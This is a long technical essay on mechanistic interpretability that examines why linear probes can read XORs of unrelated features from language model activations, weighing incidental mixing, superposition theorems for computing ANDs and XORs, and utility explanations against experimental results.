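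Nothing in the model's training would lead it to encode the random labels, so the probe can predict them only by learning which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses the random labels. If a probe is 97% accurate on parts of speech and 95% accurate on random labels, the 97% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

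The same idea applies to Marks's experiment, with combinations of words in place of single words. The presence or absence of the name and the "not" gives four combinations, all of which are in the training data. A control task would give each combination a random label. If two combinations get the label 1 and two get 0, there are six possible labellings: has_alice, has_not, the negation of each, their XOR and the negation of the XOR. The XOR of two unrelated features is therefore one of the arbitrary labellings a control task might use.

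By this standard, Marks's probes had almost no selectivity, because they read an arbitrary labelling of the four combinations about as well as they read the features themselves. This weakens the case for treating an accurate probe as a sign that the model tracks a feature. Even if a probe accurately reads an XOR with a natural meaning, such as whether a claim would be true without its "not", that accuracy alone is no reason to think the model uses the feature, since a probe can read the arbitrary "Alice" XOR "not" just as well.

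The probe's flexibility alone does not explain the result. If the model encoded the two features additively, a linear probe could not exceed 75% accuracy on new statements, however many weights it had. The probe for has_alice XOR has_not also did not exceed 75% on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, which has just as many dimensions. The interaction between features that the probe uses must therefore come from something the model learned in training.

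## Could XORs be a by-product of ordinary computation?

Training could produce an interaction between "Alice" and "not" even if the model has no use for their XOR. Nonlinear steps mix features, and a probe might be detecting the mixture. Rohin Shah calls such explanations incidental, as opposed to explanations in which the model benefits from having XORs available. Most of the incidental explanations come from *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* and the comments on it, and they differ in where the mixing happens.

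### Interaction in a single neuron

A made-up neuron is enough to illustrate the mixing. Suppose it computes R(*pa* + *qb* + *t*), where R is the ReLU function and the features *a* and *b* are each +1 if present and −1 if absent. The numbers *p* and *q* are the neuron's weights on the two features, and *t* is its bias plus everything else it reads. The formula for the interaction term then gives

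*w* = ¼ [R(*p* + *q* + *t*) − R(*p* − *q* + *t*) − R(−*p* + *q* + *t*) + R(−*p* − *q* + *t*)].

With *p* = *q* = 1, the result depends on *t*:

| *a* | *b* | Output if *t* = 0 | Output if *t* = 3 | Output if *t* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Interaction | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU returns its input if the input is above zero, and returns zero otherwise. If all four sums are above zero, the neuron adds the two features' effects, and if all four are below zero, it outputs zero. An interaction appears only when some sums are above zero and others are below, which here requires *t* to be between −2 and 2. At *t* = 0 the interaction is 0.5, as large as the effect of either feature on its own.

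Most neurons take input from many features at once, so any one feature usually contributes little. If *p* = *q* = 0.1 and *t* varies across inputs as a standard normal variable, the kink falls between the cases only about 16% of the time. The interaction averages about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for each feature's own effect.

For small weights, a feature's own effect averages about *p*/2 and the interaction about 0.4*pq*. Halving both weights halves each feature's own effect but quarters the interaction, so the interaction between weak features is much smaller than their individual effects. If the variation in *t* were independent noise in each neuron, a probe averaging over such neurons would need about 150 times as many neurons to read the XOR as reliably as it reads either feature.

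The average interaction also depends on how much the rest of the text varies. If the standard deviation of *t* rises tenfold, the average interaction falls tenfold, while each feature's own effect stays at *p*/2. XORs should therefore be easier to read in short, uniform texts than in long, varied ones. This fits the difference between the results on Marks's city statements and on Amazon reviews.

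The MLP layers of LLaMA-2 use a smooth curve instead of ReLU, so the interaction has no sharp cut-off. They also multiply the curve's output by a second weighted sum, which is another source of interaction.

### Shuffled and random weights

If mixing by chance were enough to make XORs readable, they should also be readable in an untrained network. Marks tested this on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B after shuffling each set of weights along its last dimension. He shuffled the weights rather than drawing new ones because shuffling erases what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' basic statistical properties.

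Probes on the shuffled model could still detect has_alice and has_not, as expected, because a token starts with the same vector every time it appears, even if that vector is scrambled. But the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy, so Marks concluded that chance mixing was not the explanation.

The result rules out the simplest version of the idea, that any network with this architecture would produce XORs, but it is weaker evidence against the other versions. Shuffling also destroys the attention patterns that carry the name and the "not" to the full stop, so both features may be faint there. As in the single-neuron example, faint features can be readable even when their interaction is not. Marks's way of splitting the data also put the XOR probe at a disadvantage.

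One commenter objected that a random network was the wrong comparison, arguing that training favours general-purpose representations from which later layers can read many things with little computation, whereas a random network has not been trained to form them. The commenter predicted that XOR probes would do worse before layer 14. That result would be only weak evidence for this view, since most accounts predict weaker interactions after fewer nonlinear steps.

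Fabien Roger, who distrusted the accuracies far below 50% in Marks's results, ran a quick test. He passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer. The features were the entries of the input vector. Probes could read the XORs when the input was many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every entry was a separate feature.

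The single-neuron calculation suggests why copies help. A vector of 1,000 entries could hold 1,000 separate features, or ten features copied 100 times each. If a neuron's total input has a standard deviation of 1, a typical feature has a weight of about 0.03 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, which makes the interaction between two features roughly 0.0004 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Ten features also form only 45 pairs, compared with 499,500 for 1,000 features, so there are fewer interactions to tell apart.

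So random weights can make XORs readable, and Marks's negative result does not hold in general. Roger's effect requires features to be stored redundantly, however. He thought that transformers are often very redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough to produce it. His network also had no attention layers.

Sparse features may need less redundancy, because with three features present instead of a thousand, there is much less interference when reading any one pair. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a one-layer ReLU network on 100 features, only a few of them present at a time, to output the AND of every pair. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier account of the experiment, describes a variant with random first-layer weights, where only the final weighted sums were trained. Its error was worse by only a constant factor. Other weighted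 sums of the same neurons give XOR instead of AND.

### Interference between features

Hoagy Cunningham suggested that the model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and vice versa, rather than computing the XOR as a separate quantity. In the notation used for the interaction term, switching *a* from absent to present moves the activations by 2(*u* + *w*) if *b* is present and by 2(*u* − *w*) if it is absent. If those two shifts differ consistently, *w* is not zero, and a probe may be able to read it in a space of thousands of dimensions.

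Cunningham's main example was attention. An attention layer has several heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The weights come from a function called softmax, which makes them add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others.

Suppose an attention head gives "Alice" and "not" nine times as much weight as each of nine other tokens. If only "Alice" is present, it gets 9/18 of the attention, or a half. If "not" is also present, "Alice" gets 9/27, or a third. The head passes on a third less information about "Alice" whenever the statement contains "not". In this example, the interaction between the two tokens is a fifth as large as the effect of "Alice".

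Cunningham expected something similar in MLP layers but did not know the exact mechanism. He guessed that when the first feature is present, a neuron that responds to both features would be closer to saturation and so respond less to the second. A ReLU neuron can do the opposite and output zero unless both features are present. This reverses the sign of the interaction, but a probe can use either sign equally well.

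Training might not remove this interference because keeping features fully independent uses model capacity. Cunningham expected models to compute features in a "good enough" but messy way, because this fits more computation into the same number of layers.

He drew several predictions from the idea. Small models should show some interference, a feature's direction should be similar whether or not the other feature is present, and XORs should become more visible as a model has to track more features. The first has little support so far, given the results on Pythia-70m. The second fits the low salience of the XOR in Marks's plots. But as Cunningham admitted, a model that computed XORs directly, rather than as a by-product, would probably give them low salience too.

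He also proposed three experiments:

- Train a small network on a task with a known set of features and no use for their XORs, then probe for the XORs.
- Write the weights by hand, so that no part of the network can be devoted to XORs, and probe again.
- Disable the heads and neurons that matter most for *a*, and check whether *a* XOR *b* is still readable.

He had less confidence in the last one, because it might destroy a genuine XOR feature or leave some of the interference in place.

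Newgas's network nearly matches the first experiment. Its task does not include XORs, but it does require ANDs, and an accurate AND makes the XOR readable. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* suggests that two unrelated sets of ANDs might share all the neurons of a layer, because averaging over more neurons reduces error. A probe could then read XORs across the two sets, even though no task combined them. This is closer to "Alice" and "not", but the toy network was trained on every pair, which does not test the suggestion.

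### Tests on trained models

The most direct later evidence on interference concerns parallelism, the cosine between a feature's direction when a second feature is absent and its direction when that feature is present. An additive code has a parallelism of 1. If the interaction term *w* is at right angles to the feature's average direction *u* and a fifth as long, parallelism falls only to about 0.92, so the two directions can be nearly parallel even when the features clearly interact.

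Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) proved in *How are linear representations learned?* that erf (an S-shaped curve) and the ReLU family of nonlinearities can never raise positive parallelism and generally lower it. Both therefore tend to strengthen the interaction relative to the feature. The proof generalizes the single-neuron result under these assumptions: the layer is infinitely wide, the inputs to its neurons are normally distributed, and the data treat the two values of each feature symmetrically.

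They then replaced a nonlinearity in a trained language model, Gemma 4 E2B, with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. The nonlinearity was the GELU in the MLP layer just before the final activations. The features were 18 bilingual contrasts, such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Parallelism rose for all 18 contrasts. Probes transferred to new cases at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

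This is good evidence that ordinary nonlinear steps produce interactions in a real model. However, Yang and colleagues did not probe for XORs, and a gain of one point suggests that this layer contributed modestly. Interactions also do not always increase with depth. In small image networks that the same researchers trained, later layers had higher parallelism than earlier ones, so the learned weights can undo some of the mixing. But in language models, Houghton and colleagues found an interaction that grew across the layers.

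The model should also be able to do without a by-product. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested this with prompts about intervals. In a typical prompt, an event runs from January to March, which is as long as from May to a month the model must supply ("July"). They split Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token into an average, an effect for each of the three given months, an interaction for each pair, and a three-way interaction.

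Of the three intervals between the months, the task requires only the one between the first two. Yet all three pairwise interactions were strongly organised by the corresponding interval. The model normally ranked the right month among its top three guesses in 85% of prompts. This accuracy barely changed at any layer when Arora and colleagues removed either of the two unneeded interactions, but it dropped sharply around layers 15 to 17 when they removed the needed one. In control experiments, the pairwise structure could arise merely because two months occurred in the same text.

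So a language model can represent a strong, orderly interaction that it does not seem to need for the task at hand. This does not settle the case of "Alice" and "not", because months are closely related and tracking the intervals between them would help a model with other texts. Also, the researchers removed each term at one layer and one token, so later layers might have rebuilt it from the earlier tokens.

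From about layer 18 onwards, the model did better than normal when the researchers kept only the average and the three-way interaction. They suggest that the other interactions may disturb the final steps. But the same edit also removed the separate effects of the months, which could equally explain the improvement.

Some tests of additivity would miss a weak interaction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the share of explained variance that comes from the interaction between a task and a token, and treats a small share as confirmation of the additive model. This is reasonable for describing the activations as a whole, but a probe may still read the XOR almost perfectly from an interaction that accounts for 1% of the variance.

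### Pooling many real features

Marks gave the most weight to a different explanation, in which the probe reads the XOR using features that the model computes because they are useful. Suppose *a* is "the first name is Michael" and *b* is "the last name is Jordan". Their AND identifies Michael Jordan, so a model has an obvious use for it and might store it along a separate direction. A probe could then use the stored AND to read the XOR.

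"Alice" and "not" have no such natural conjunction. But the model may represent many features that are each slightly more common, or slightly stronger, when both words are present than their separate effects would predict. One might be a feature for a woman denying something. These features would have to be nonlinear functions of *a* and *b*. None of them would predict the conjunction well alone, but a probe with 5,120 weights can combine them all.

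The shuffled model is no evidence against this account, because shuffling destroys the useful features along with everything else the model learned.

Marks still found it a bit surprising, because near-perfect accuracy would need either a great many features with the right correlations or a few with the right correlations and very little noise. He saw no reason to expect either for two arbitrary features. For the first option, suppose that each feature's average differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between cases where the XOR is true and cases where it is false, once the probe has cancelled the separate effects of *a* and *b*. With independent, normally distributed noise, the probe would need about 540 such features to reach 99% accuracy. It would need more if the features shared some of their noise.

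His dataset may make the second option less surprising than it looks. The statements are so alike that most features that might add noise are constant, and the correlations only have to hold within that dataset. This could be tested on other kinds of text, where an XOR probe that depends on accidental correlations among city statements should fail even if the probes for "Alice" and "not" still work.

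Pooling and interference could both occur, and they could be hard to tell apart by probing alone. Under interference, the XOR signal should come mainly from the heads and neurons that carry "Alice" and "not". Under pooling, much of the signal should come from components that compute something else, and disabling those components should reduce the XOR probe's accuracy more than that of the probes for the two features.

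### Why larger combinations should fade

If models made the XOR of any two readable features readable, the same rule would apply to that XOR and a third feature, and so on. Shah instead expected incidental XORs to become weaker as they combine more basic features (his "decay postulate"). This would explain why the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is less salient than either word, and why an XOR of three features might not be readable at all. The model would not need to track which features are basic.

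Shah offered the postulate as a natural guess, without deriving it. For weak features, it follows from the single-neuron calculation. With weights of 0.1, a feature's own effect averages 0.05 and a two-way interaction averages 0.004. Each further feature multiplies the result by another small weight, so a three-way interaction averages less than 0.00025, whatever the average value of *t*.

Strong features may not follow the pattern. For example, a neuron that computes R(*a* + *b* + *c* + 1) has two-way and three-way interactions of the same size, 0.25. The postulate is therefore most likely to hold for features that each make up a small part of a neuron's input.

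The same product of weights supports Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that more salient features take part in more XORs. Doubling the strength of "not" roughly doubles its interaction with every weak feature that reaches the same neurons. An XOR also requires that both features reach the same neurons or heads and that the rest of the text not vary too much.

Marks pointed out that some XORs are highly salient, such as the truth of a statement that may or may not contain "not", and that these would be hard to explain as accidental mixing. Shah replied that such XORs are salient because they are useful, and that he expected models to contain both incidental and useful XORs.

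Arora and colleagues' control experiments fit this division. When they removed the task from the prompt but kept the three months, the pairwise interactions could still be organised by intervals, but the three-way interaction was no longer organised by the answer. With the task in place, the three-way interaction grew sharply around layers 17 and 18, where the model began to rely on it.

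## How can one layer make every pairwise conjunction readable?

If a model makes the XOR of any two of 1,000 features readable, it does so for 499,500 pairs, about a hundred times as many as the 5,120 numbers that LLaMA-2-13B holds for each token. An accurate AND is enough to make a pair's XOR readable, and Hänni and colleagues prove that one layer can provide accurate ANDs for that many pairs at once, provided that only a few features are present in any one input.

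In the universal AND task, or U-AND, the input is a list of *m* features, each 0 or 1, and at most *s* of them are 1. A single layer of *d* ReLU neurons must compute activations such that, for every pair of features, some weighted sum of the activations is within a small error ε of the pair's AND.

The naive solution uses one neuron per pair. A neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) gives the AND of *a* and *b* exactly, whatever the other features are. But this takes 4,950 neurons for 100 features and nearly half a million for 1,000.

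### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues instead let each neuron serve many pairs:

1. Connect each feature to each neuron with the same small probability *p*, always with weight 1. Each neuron then reads a random subset of the features.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is now the number of features present in its subset, minus 1, or 0 if none are present.
3. To read *a* AND *b*, average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both *a* and *b*.

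Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and *p* is 0.05. Each neuron takes input from about 50 features, and any two features share about 25 neurons. If *a* and *b* are the only features present, all their shared neurons output 1, so the average output of those neurons is 1.

If *a* is present with some third feature *c*, but *b* is absent, the answer should be 0. A shared neuron outputs 1 only if its subset also contains *c*. About one in twenty do, so the average is about 0.05. If the two features present are neither *a* nor *b*, a shared neuron outputs 1 only if its subset contains both, and the average is about 0.0025.

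The method depends on sparsity because each extra feature adds to the error. If *a* is present along with 20 features other than *b*, then on average each shared neuron receives input from one of those 20, so the readout is about 1, the same as if *b* were present.

These are averages over random connections, and with half a million pairs, some will be far from the average. Two features might share only a handful of neurons, most of which also read the same third feature. To rule this out for every pair, Hänni and colleagues set *p* to log²*m*/√*d*, so that each pair shares about log⁴*m* neurons. Both *p* and the error shrink as the layer gets wider.

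### How many neurons it takes

Their first three theorems give these widths, leaving out powers of log *m*:

| Theorem | Input features | First-layer weights | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | each has its own input number | random subsets | 1/ε² |
| 2 | in superposition | chosen to suit the inputs | √*m*/ε² |
| 3 | each has its own input number | random, normally distributed | 1/ε² |

In Theorems 1 and 3, the width depends on the number of features *m* only through its logarithm, but this result describes very large *m*, and the logarithmic factors matter. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a width proportional to log⁸*m*/ε². If the constant were 1 and ε were 0.1, the construction would need fewer neurons than the naive solution only above about 400,000 features. Real networks might need far fewer neurons than the construction, since the proof is not designed to minimize the width.

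In their abstract, Hänni and colleagues give the width of the one-layer network as *m*^(2/3), even for inputs in superposition. This is larger than the √*m* in Theorem 2. The exponent 2/3 comes from a later theorem about deep networks. Errors would grow if one approximate AND layer fed directly into another, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers between the AND layers. A correction layer reads each feature, writes it to a new random set of neurons and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number.

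Rounding works only if the total error in a neuron is below 1/3. If we ignore logarithms and treat *s* as fixed, each neuron receives about *m*/√*d* features, and reading each one adds an error of about 1/√*d* with a random sign. The sum of random errors grows as the square root of their number, so the total is about √*m*/*d*^(3/4). This is small only if *d* is larger than about *m*^(2/3).

The same estimate applies to a single layer of random subsets that reads features in superposition. The weights in the proof sketch of Theorem 2 would therefore also need about *m*^(2/3) neurons, which may be why the abstract gives that figure. Dense random weights avoid the problem. Hänni and colleagues use them to get an error of about 1/√*d* even when *m* is any fixed power of *d*, as long as the number of features present is always the same.

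### Random weights are enough

Theorem 3 matters most for XORs because the layer needs no design or training. Every neuron reads every feature with a random weight, and the bias is zero. The readout for *a* AND *b* adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for *a* and *b* have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result.

If only *a* and *b* are present and the weights come from a standard normal distribution, the same-sign neurons output 0.80 on average and the different-sign neurons 0.33. Two weights of the same sign add up to a large positive or large negative sum, and ReLU keeps the positive ones, while weights of different signs partly cancel. If only *a* is present, the sign of the weight for *b* doesn't matter and both groups average 0.40. The difference between the two averages is 0.47 when both features are present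 and 0 otherwise, so dividing it by 0.47 gives the AND.

A single random neuron has a small interaction between *a* and *b*, whose sign depends on the neuron's two weights. The readout flips the negative interactions so that the contributions of thousands of neurons add up.

Hänni and colleagues conclude that probes may detect concepts that a network never uses, and that this "could explain" Marks's XORs. Their theorem is about ANDs, but a random layer also makes single features readable, so a readout can compute XOR as *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*). A readout can also target XOR directly by giving each neuron one of four weights, depending on the signs of the neuron's input weights for *a* and *b*. These four weights are enough to set the average output for each combination of *a* and *b*.

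Some of the same researchers tested this on small networks in 2024. They trained a narrow layer on U-AND and on U-XOR, the same task with XOR in place of AND. Then they replaced the first layer with random weights, froze it and trained only the readout. The errors were about as small with random weights as with trained ones. In a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, all but the largest errors were below 1/4, the best a weighted sum of the inputs can do for AND (1/2 for XOR).

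The researchers called this evidence weak. They did not yet know how small an error should count as solving the task, and they still wanted to try other loss functions and longer training. Their theory did not settle the matter at that size either, because they expected an average error of 1/√*d* times a constant they guessed was below 10, which for 100 neurons allows any average error up to 1.

### What a trained layer learned

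Newgas trained a network with 1,000 neurons, about a fifth of what the naive solution needs, on inputs that each contained exactly three of 100 possible features. A second, purely linear layer read out the ANDs. Since almost every AND is 0 on any input, a network can get a low loss by always outputting 0. Newgas prevented this by giving equal total weight in the loss to pairs with neither feature present, pairs with one and pairs with both.

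Every neuron in the trained layer had a nonzero weight on every feature, unlike the random subsets of Theorem 1, in which most weights are zero. Each neuron used just two weight values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. Training produced this dense solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. Newgas suspects that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours spreading each computation over many neurons.

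For any two features *a* and *b*, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights for *a* and *b*. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their outputs are:

| *a* | *b* | Class A (0.1, 0.1) | Class B1 (0.1, −0.25) | Class B2 (−0.25, 0.1) | Class C (−0.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
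| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A readout assigns a weight to the average output of each class. Three of the possible readouts are:

- *a* AND *b* = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- *a* XOR *b* = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C
- *a* = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

If both features are present, for example, only class A is active, so the AND readout is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the XOR readout is 0. If only *a* is present, classes A and B1 both output 0.15. They cancel in the AND readout, while the XOR readout is (20/3) × 0.15 = 1. (Newgas prints the readout for *a* with B1 and B2 exchanged, but by the table that version gives *b*.)

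Because the four columns are linearly independent, some combination of them gives any of the sixteen functions of *a* and *b*.

However, reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a single feature. The length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squares) is about 6.8 for *a* and 16.3 for the XOR. Letting the probe add a constant lowers these lengths to 6.7 and 13.7. The XOR readout also relies most on class C, which contains only about a sixteenth of the neurons. When the weights are spread over individual neurons, the XOR's weight vector is about 3.5 times as long as the one for *a*, so it amplifies independent noise in the neurons about 3.5 times as much.

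Researchers usually fit probes with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. If the training data do not distinguish *a* from *a* XOR *b*, as when *b* is always absent, the penalty favours the readout that needs smaller weights, which here is *a*. Newgas notes that this preference can reverse for some mixtures of the two weight values if the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares.

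The other 98 features add noise to the table, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. By Newgas's approximate analysis, the variance of this noise is proportional to *s*²/*d* for the dense solution and to *s*/(√*d* log²*m*) for random subsets. The dense solution is therefore better in wide layers with few features present. Its individual neurons are noisier than those in the random-subset solution, but the readout for each conjunction averages over all of them.

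The solution failed once about ten features were present, especially if the network had no more neurons than features. Sometimes the network gave an additive answer, 0.4(*a* + *b*), for every pair. At other times the first layer stayed close to its random starting weights, and the learning happened in the readout.

Newgas does not expect the two-valued weights to appear outside toy models. Random weights gave a similar pattern of readouts, so more generally, a dense random mixture followed by ReLU is enough to make the conjunctions readable. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* notes that there is only indirect evidence of such a circuit in a real language model.

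### Readable to a probe, or usable by the next layer

These results depend heavily on the readout. Newgas's readout layer had 10 million weights for 1,000 neurons, and a real model has no comparable readout after each layer. To build on its ANDs, a model has to pass them to the next layer through a limited number of dimensions.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that a network computing *m*′ chosen ANDs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition, needs at least about √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons. They also give a construction that needs about √*m*′ log *m*′, assuming that the number of features present is bounded.

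The lower bound comes from counting. There are 4,950 pairs of 100 features, so there are about 2^1226 ordered lists of 100 ANDs. A network design that can compute any such list needs different parameters for each one, so it needs at least 1,226 bits of parameters. In general, the parameters need about *m*′ log *m*′ bits. A layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs has about *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least about √(*m*′ log *m*′).

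For all pairs of *m* features, *m*′ is about *m*²/2, so the bound would be more than *m* neurons for large *m*. Theorem 1 uses only a power of log *m*. The results are compatible because, as Adler and Shavit point out, only the neurons are in superposition in the one-layer construction. Its inputs and outputs are separate numbers, so the matrices on either side of the neurons can have far more than *n*² weights. U-AND is also a single fixed task, so it needs no parameters to specify which pairs to compute.

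A linear probe is one row of that large readout matrix, with weights that the researcher supplies. A layer can therefore make many more conjunctions readable to probes than it can pass on in a form later layers can use. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the limits for computation over several layers. The correction layers of Hänni and colleagues allow about *d*^1.5 features, and Adler and Shavit's method, which applies a threshold after each stage, allows nearly *d*². For 5,120 dimensions, these limits would be roughly 370,000 and 26 million features, ignoring logarithms and constants.

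The two constructions also differ in which XORs they would make readable. Hänni and colleagues give each input feature its own random set of neurons, and any two sets overlap enough to provide an AND. Adler and Shavit call these sets input channels. For features that take part in few ANDs, Adler and Shavit instead use output channels, where each wanted AND has its own set of neurons that receives both inputs. Two features with no AND in common then share neurons only by chance, so their XOR should be much harder to read. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. If language models mostly work this way, U-AND is a poor explanation for useless XORs such as that of "Alice" and "not".

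Research on other toy models shows how easy it is to mistake something else for computation in superposition. In 2025, a network with 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each of 100 sparse inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces this success to noise in the labels, which arose because the network's architecture mixed other inputs into the target outputs. Without that mixing, the network did no better than baselines such as computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest.

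*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a more positive result for a version of the same task. The loss is the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. The trained network assigned each feature a sparse set of neurons, much like the random subsets of Theorem 1. However, each output depends on only one feature, so the result does not show that training would produce ANDs of many pairs.

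*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi et al., 2026) reviews this work and warns that decoding a function from a layer does not establish that training found the mechanism used in a formal construction.

### Why the shuffled model showed no XOR

Marks's probes could not read the XOR of "Alice" and "not" from a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, which is puzzling if random layers make every AND readable. Width alone is unlikely to explain this, because the model has 5,120 dimensions, more than Newgas's network had. But the theorems also assume that few features are present, that each is about equally strong and that someone supplies the right readout. All three assumptions may have been false for the shuffled model.

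Newgas estimates that the typical error of a dense readout is proportional to *s*/√*d*. Ignoring constants, the error in 5,120 dimensions is about 0.04 when three equally strong features are present, and about 1 when seventy are. No one knows how many features are present at a token of real text, and there is no reason to expect them to be sparse in a shuffled model. Features that are the same in all of Marks's statements add no noise, but they can still push neurons out of the range where *a* and *b* interact.

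Shuffled attention may also leave both "Alice" and "not" weakly represented at the full stop. If each has a tenth of the strength of the other features, each is ten times harder to read, but their AND is a hundred times harder to read.

The theorems show that a good readout exists, but a probe may not find it. With 100 features and three present at a time, there are only 161,700 possible inputs, and Newgas's network was trained on each of them many times. Marks had about 2,400 training statements. That was enough to find the interaction in the trained model, where it was evidently strong, but may have been too few to find a weak one.

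The shuffled model therefore doesn't contradict Theorem 3. But Theorem 3 doesn't explain Marks's result by itself, because random weights suffice only under conditions that training may have to create. A more direct test would take the trained model's activations at an early layer where both features are readable but their XOR is not, pass them through a single random MLP layer, and probe the output for the XOR. If the XOR became readable, training would only have to bring the two features into the same activations, and any nonlinear layer could then make their XOR readable.

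### Errors that are not random

The proofs model interference as random noise that largely cancels, where the randomness comes from the choice of weights. But a network has only one set of weights, so any errors they cause on a given input will recur every time that input does.

Hänni and colleagues can answer this objection for a single layer. If *s* is fixed, the chance of a bad error on any particular input shrinks faster than the number of possible inputs grows, so some choice of weights works for every sparse input, including one that an adversary picks.

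The objection is stronger when one layer feeds into the next. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so the directions of two features it computes cannot have a negative dot product. In the random-subset construction, *a* AND *b* and *a* AND *c* both use neurons that read *a*, so their directions tend to overlap. Their interference then has the same sign and builds up in the next layer instead of cancelling. The correction layers deal with this by writing each feature to new neurons with random signs, but a trained model may not do the same. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, where small changes to the activations barely affect the output.

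Errors can also come in clusters, because many outputs depend on the same feature readings. Suppose that a layer misreads a feature on one input in 10,000, and that each misreading spoils all 999 ANDs that involve the feature. The average is then about 0.1 errors per input, even though 99.99% of inputs have none. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a layer of threshold units that computes Boolean functions of features stored along random directions. It proves that bringing the average number of errors close to zero can take more dimensions than making it very likely that every output is correct.

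Consistent errors are less of a problem for a probe than for a model's next layer. A probe is fitted to data, so it can learn to compensate for any error that is the same throughout its training set, but not for the different errors that would arise on other kinds of text.

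## Do models compute these combinations because they need them?

A single layer can make thousands of conjunctions readable even if no later layer uses them. The main alternative to such by-product explanations is what Rohin Shah calls a utility explanation, in which training favours XORs because they help later layers work better.

### What a stored XOR would save

Shah's argument starts from a model with one direction each for *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b*. With features that are 0 or 1, every Boolean function of the two is then an exact weighted sum (plus a constant). For example:

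- *a* AND *b* = ½[*a* + *b* − (*a* XOR *b*)]
- "*b* but not *a*" = ½[*b* − *a* + (*a* XOR *b*)]

An MLP neuron can compute an AND from *a* and *b* directly, so a stored XOR saves an MLP layer only one step. A stored XOR is more useful to the parts of a transformer that apply weighted sums to the activations with no neuron in between. Attention heads use such sums to compute their attention weights, and the final step uses them to score each possible next token. If a head should attend to an earlier word only when exactly one of two features is present, some earlier layer must already have made their XOR linearly readable.

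The argument supports some kind of interaction term, but not XOR in particular, because a stored AND would serve the same purpose.

Some XORs are plainly useful, such as those that determine whether a negated statement is true or whether "No" is the right answer to a question. Marks gives a cruder example, in which a model must judge whether "The sentiment of this review is positive" is correct. Even a small model that cannot understand the review could often get this right by checking whether "great" and "positive" both occur or are both missing, which is the negation of their XOR. Marks had long wondered why the method for finding knowledge without labels worked on small models, and thought such XORs might explain it.

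When a task requires an XOR, training can produce one. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers trained on Rule 150, in which each cell of a row becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. After the first layer, probes could partly decode the neighbouring cells but did no better than chance on the XOR. After the second layer, they decoded the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. Zeroing the second layer removed all of the network's accuracy, though it also removed everything else the layer does.

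The best evidence that a language model uses an XOR of this kind comes from *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, a November 2026 paper by Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to say whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is false when exactly one of them contains "not", so the answer depends on the XOR of the two negations.

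Doan and colleagues searched for a 64-dimensional part of the activations that carries this XOR. They replaced that part with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Negating just one sentence of the other prompt should reverse the answer, and negating both should leave it unchanged. A part that carried only one of the two negations would fail this test. They report finding effective parts in both models.

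In this task, however, the XOR is almost the same as the answer. Whenever the events match, it determines whether the model should say "true" or "false", so the swap may have transferred an already formed preference for one of those answers. The swap still shows that the model computes the XOR and acts on it, but this XOR is directly useful for the task, unlike "Alice" XOR "not".

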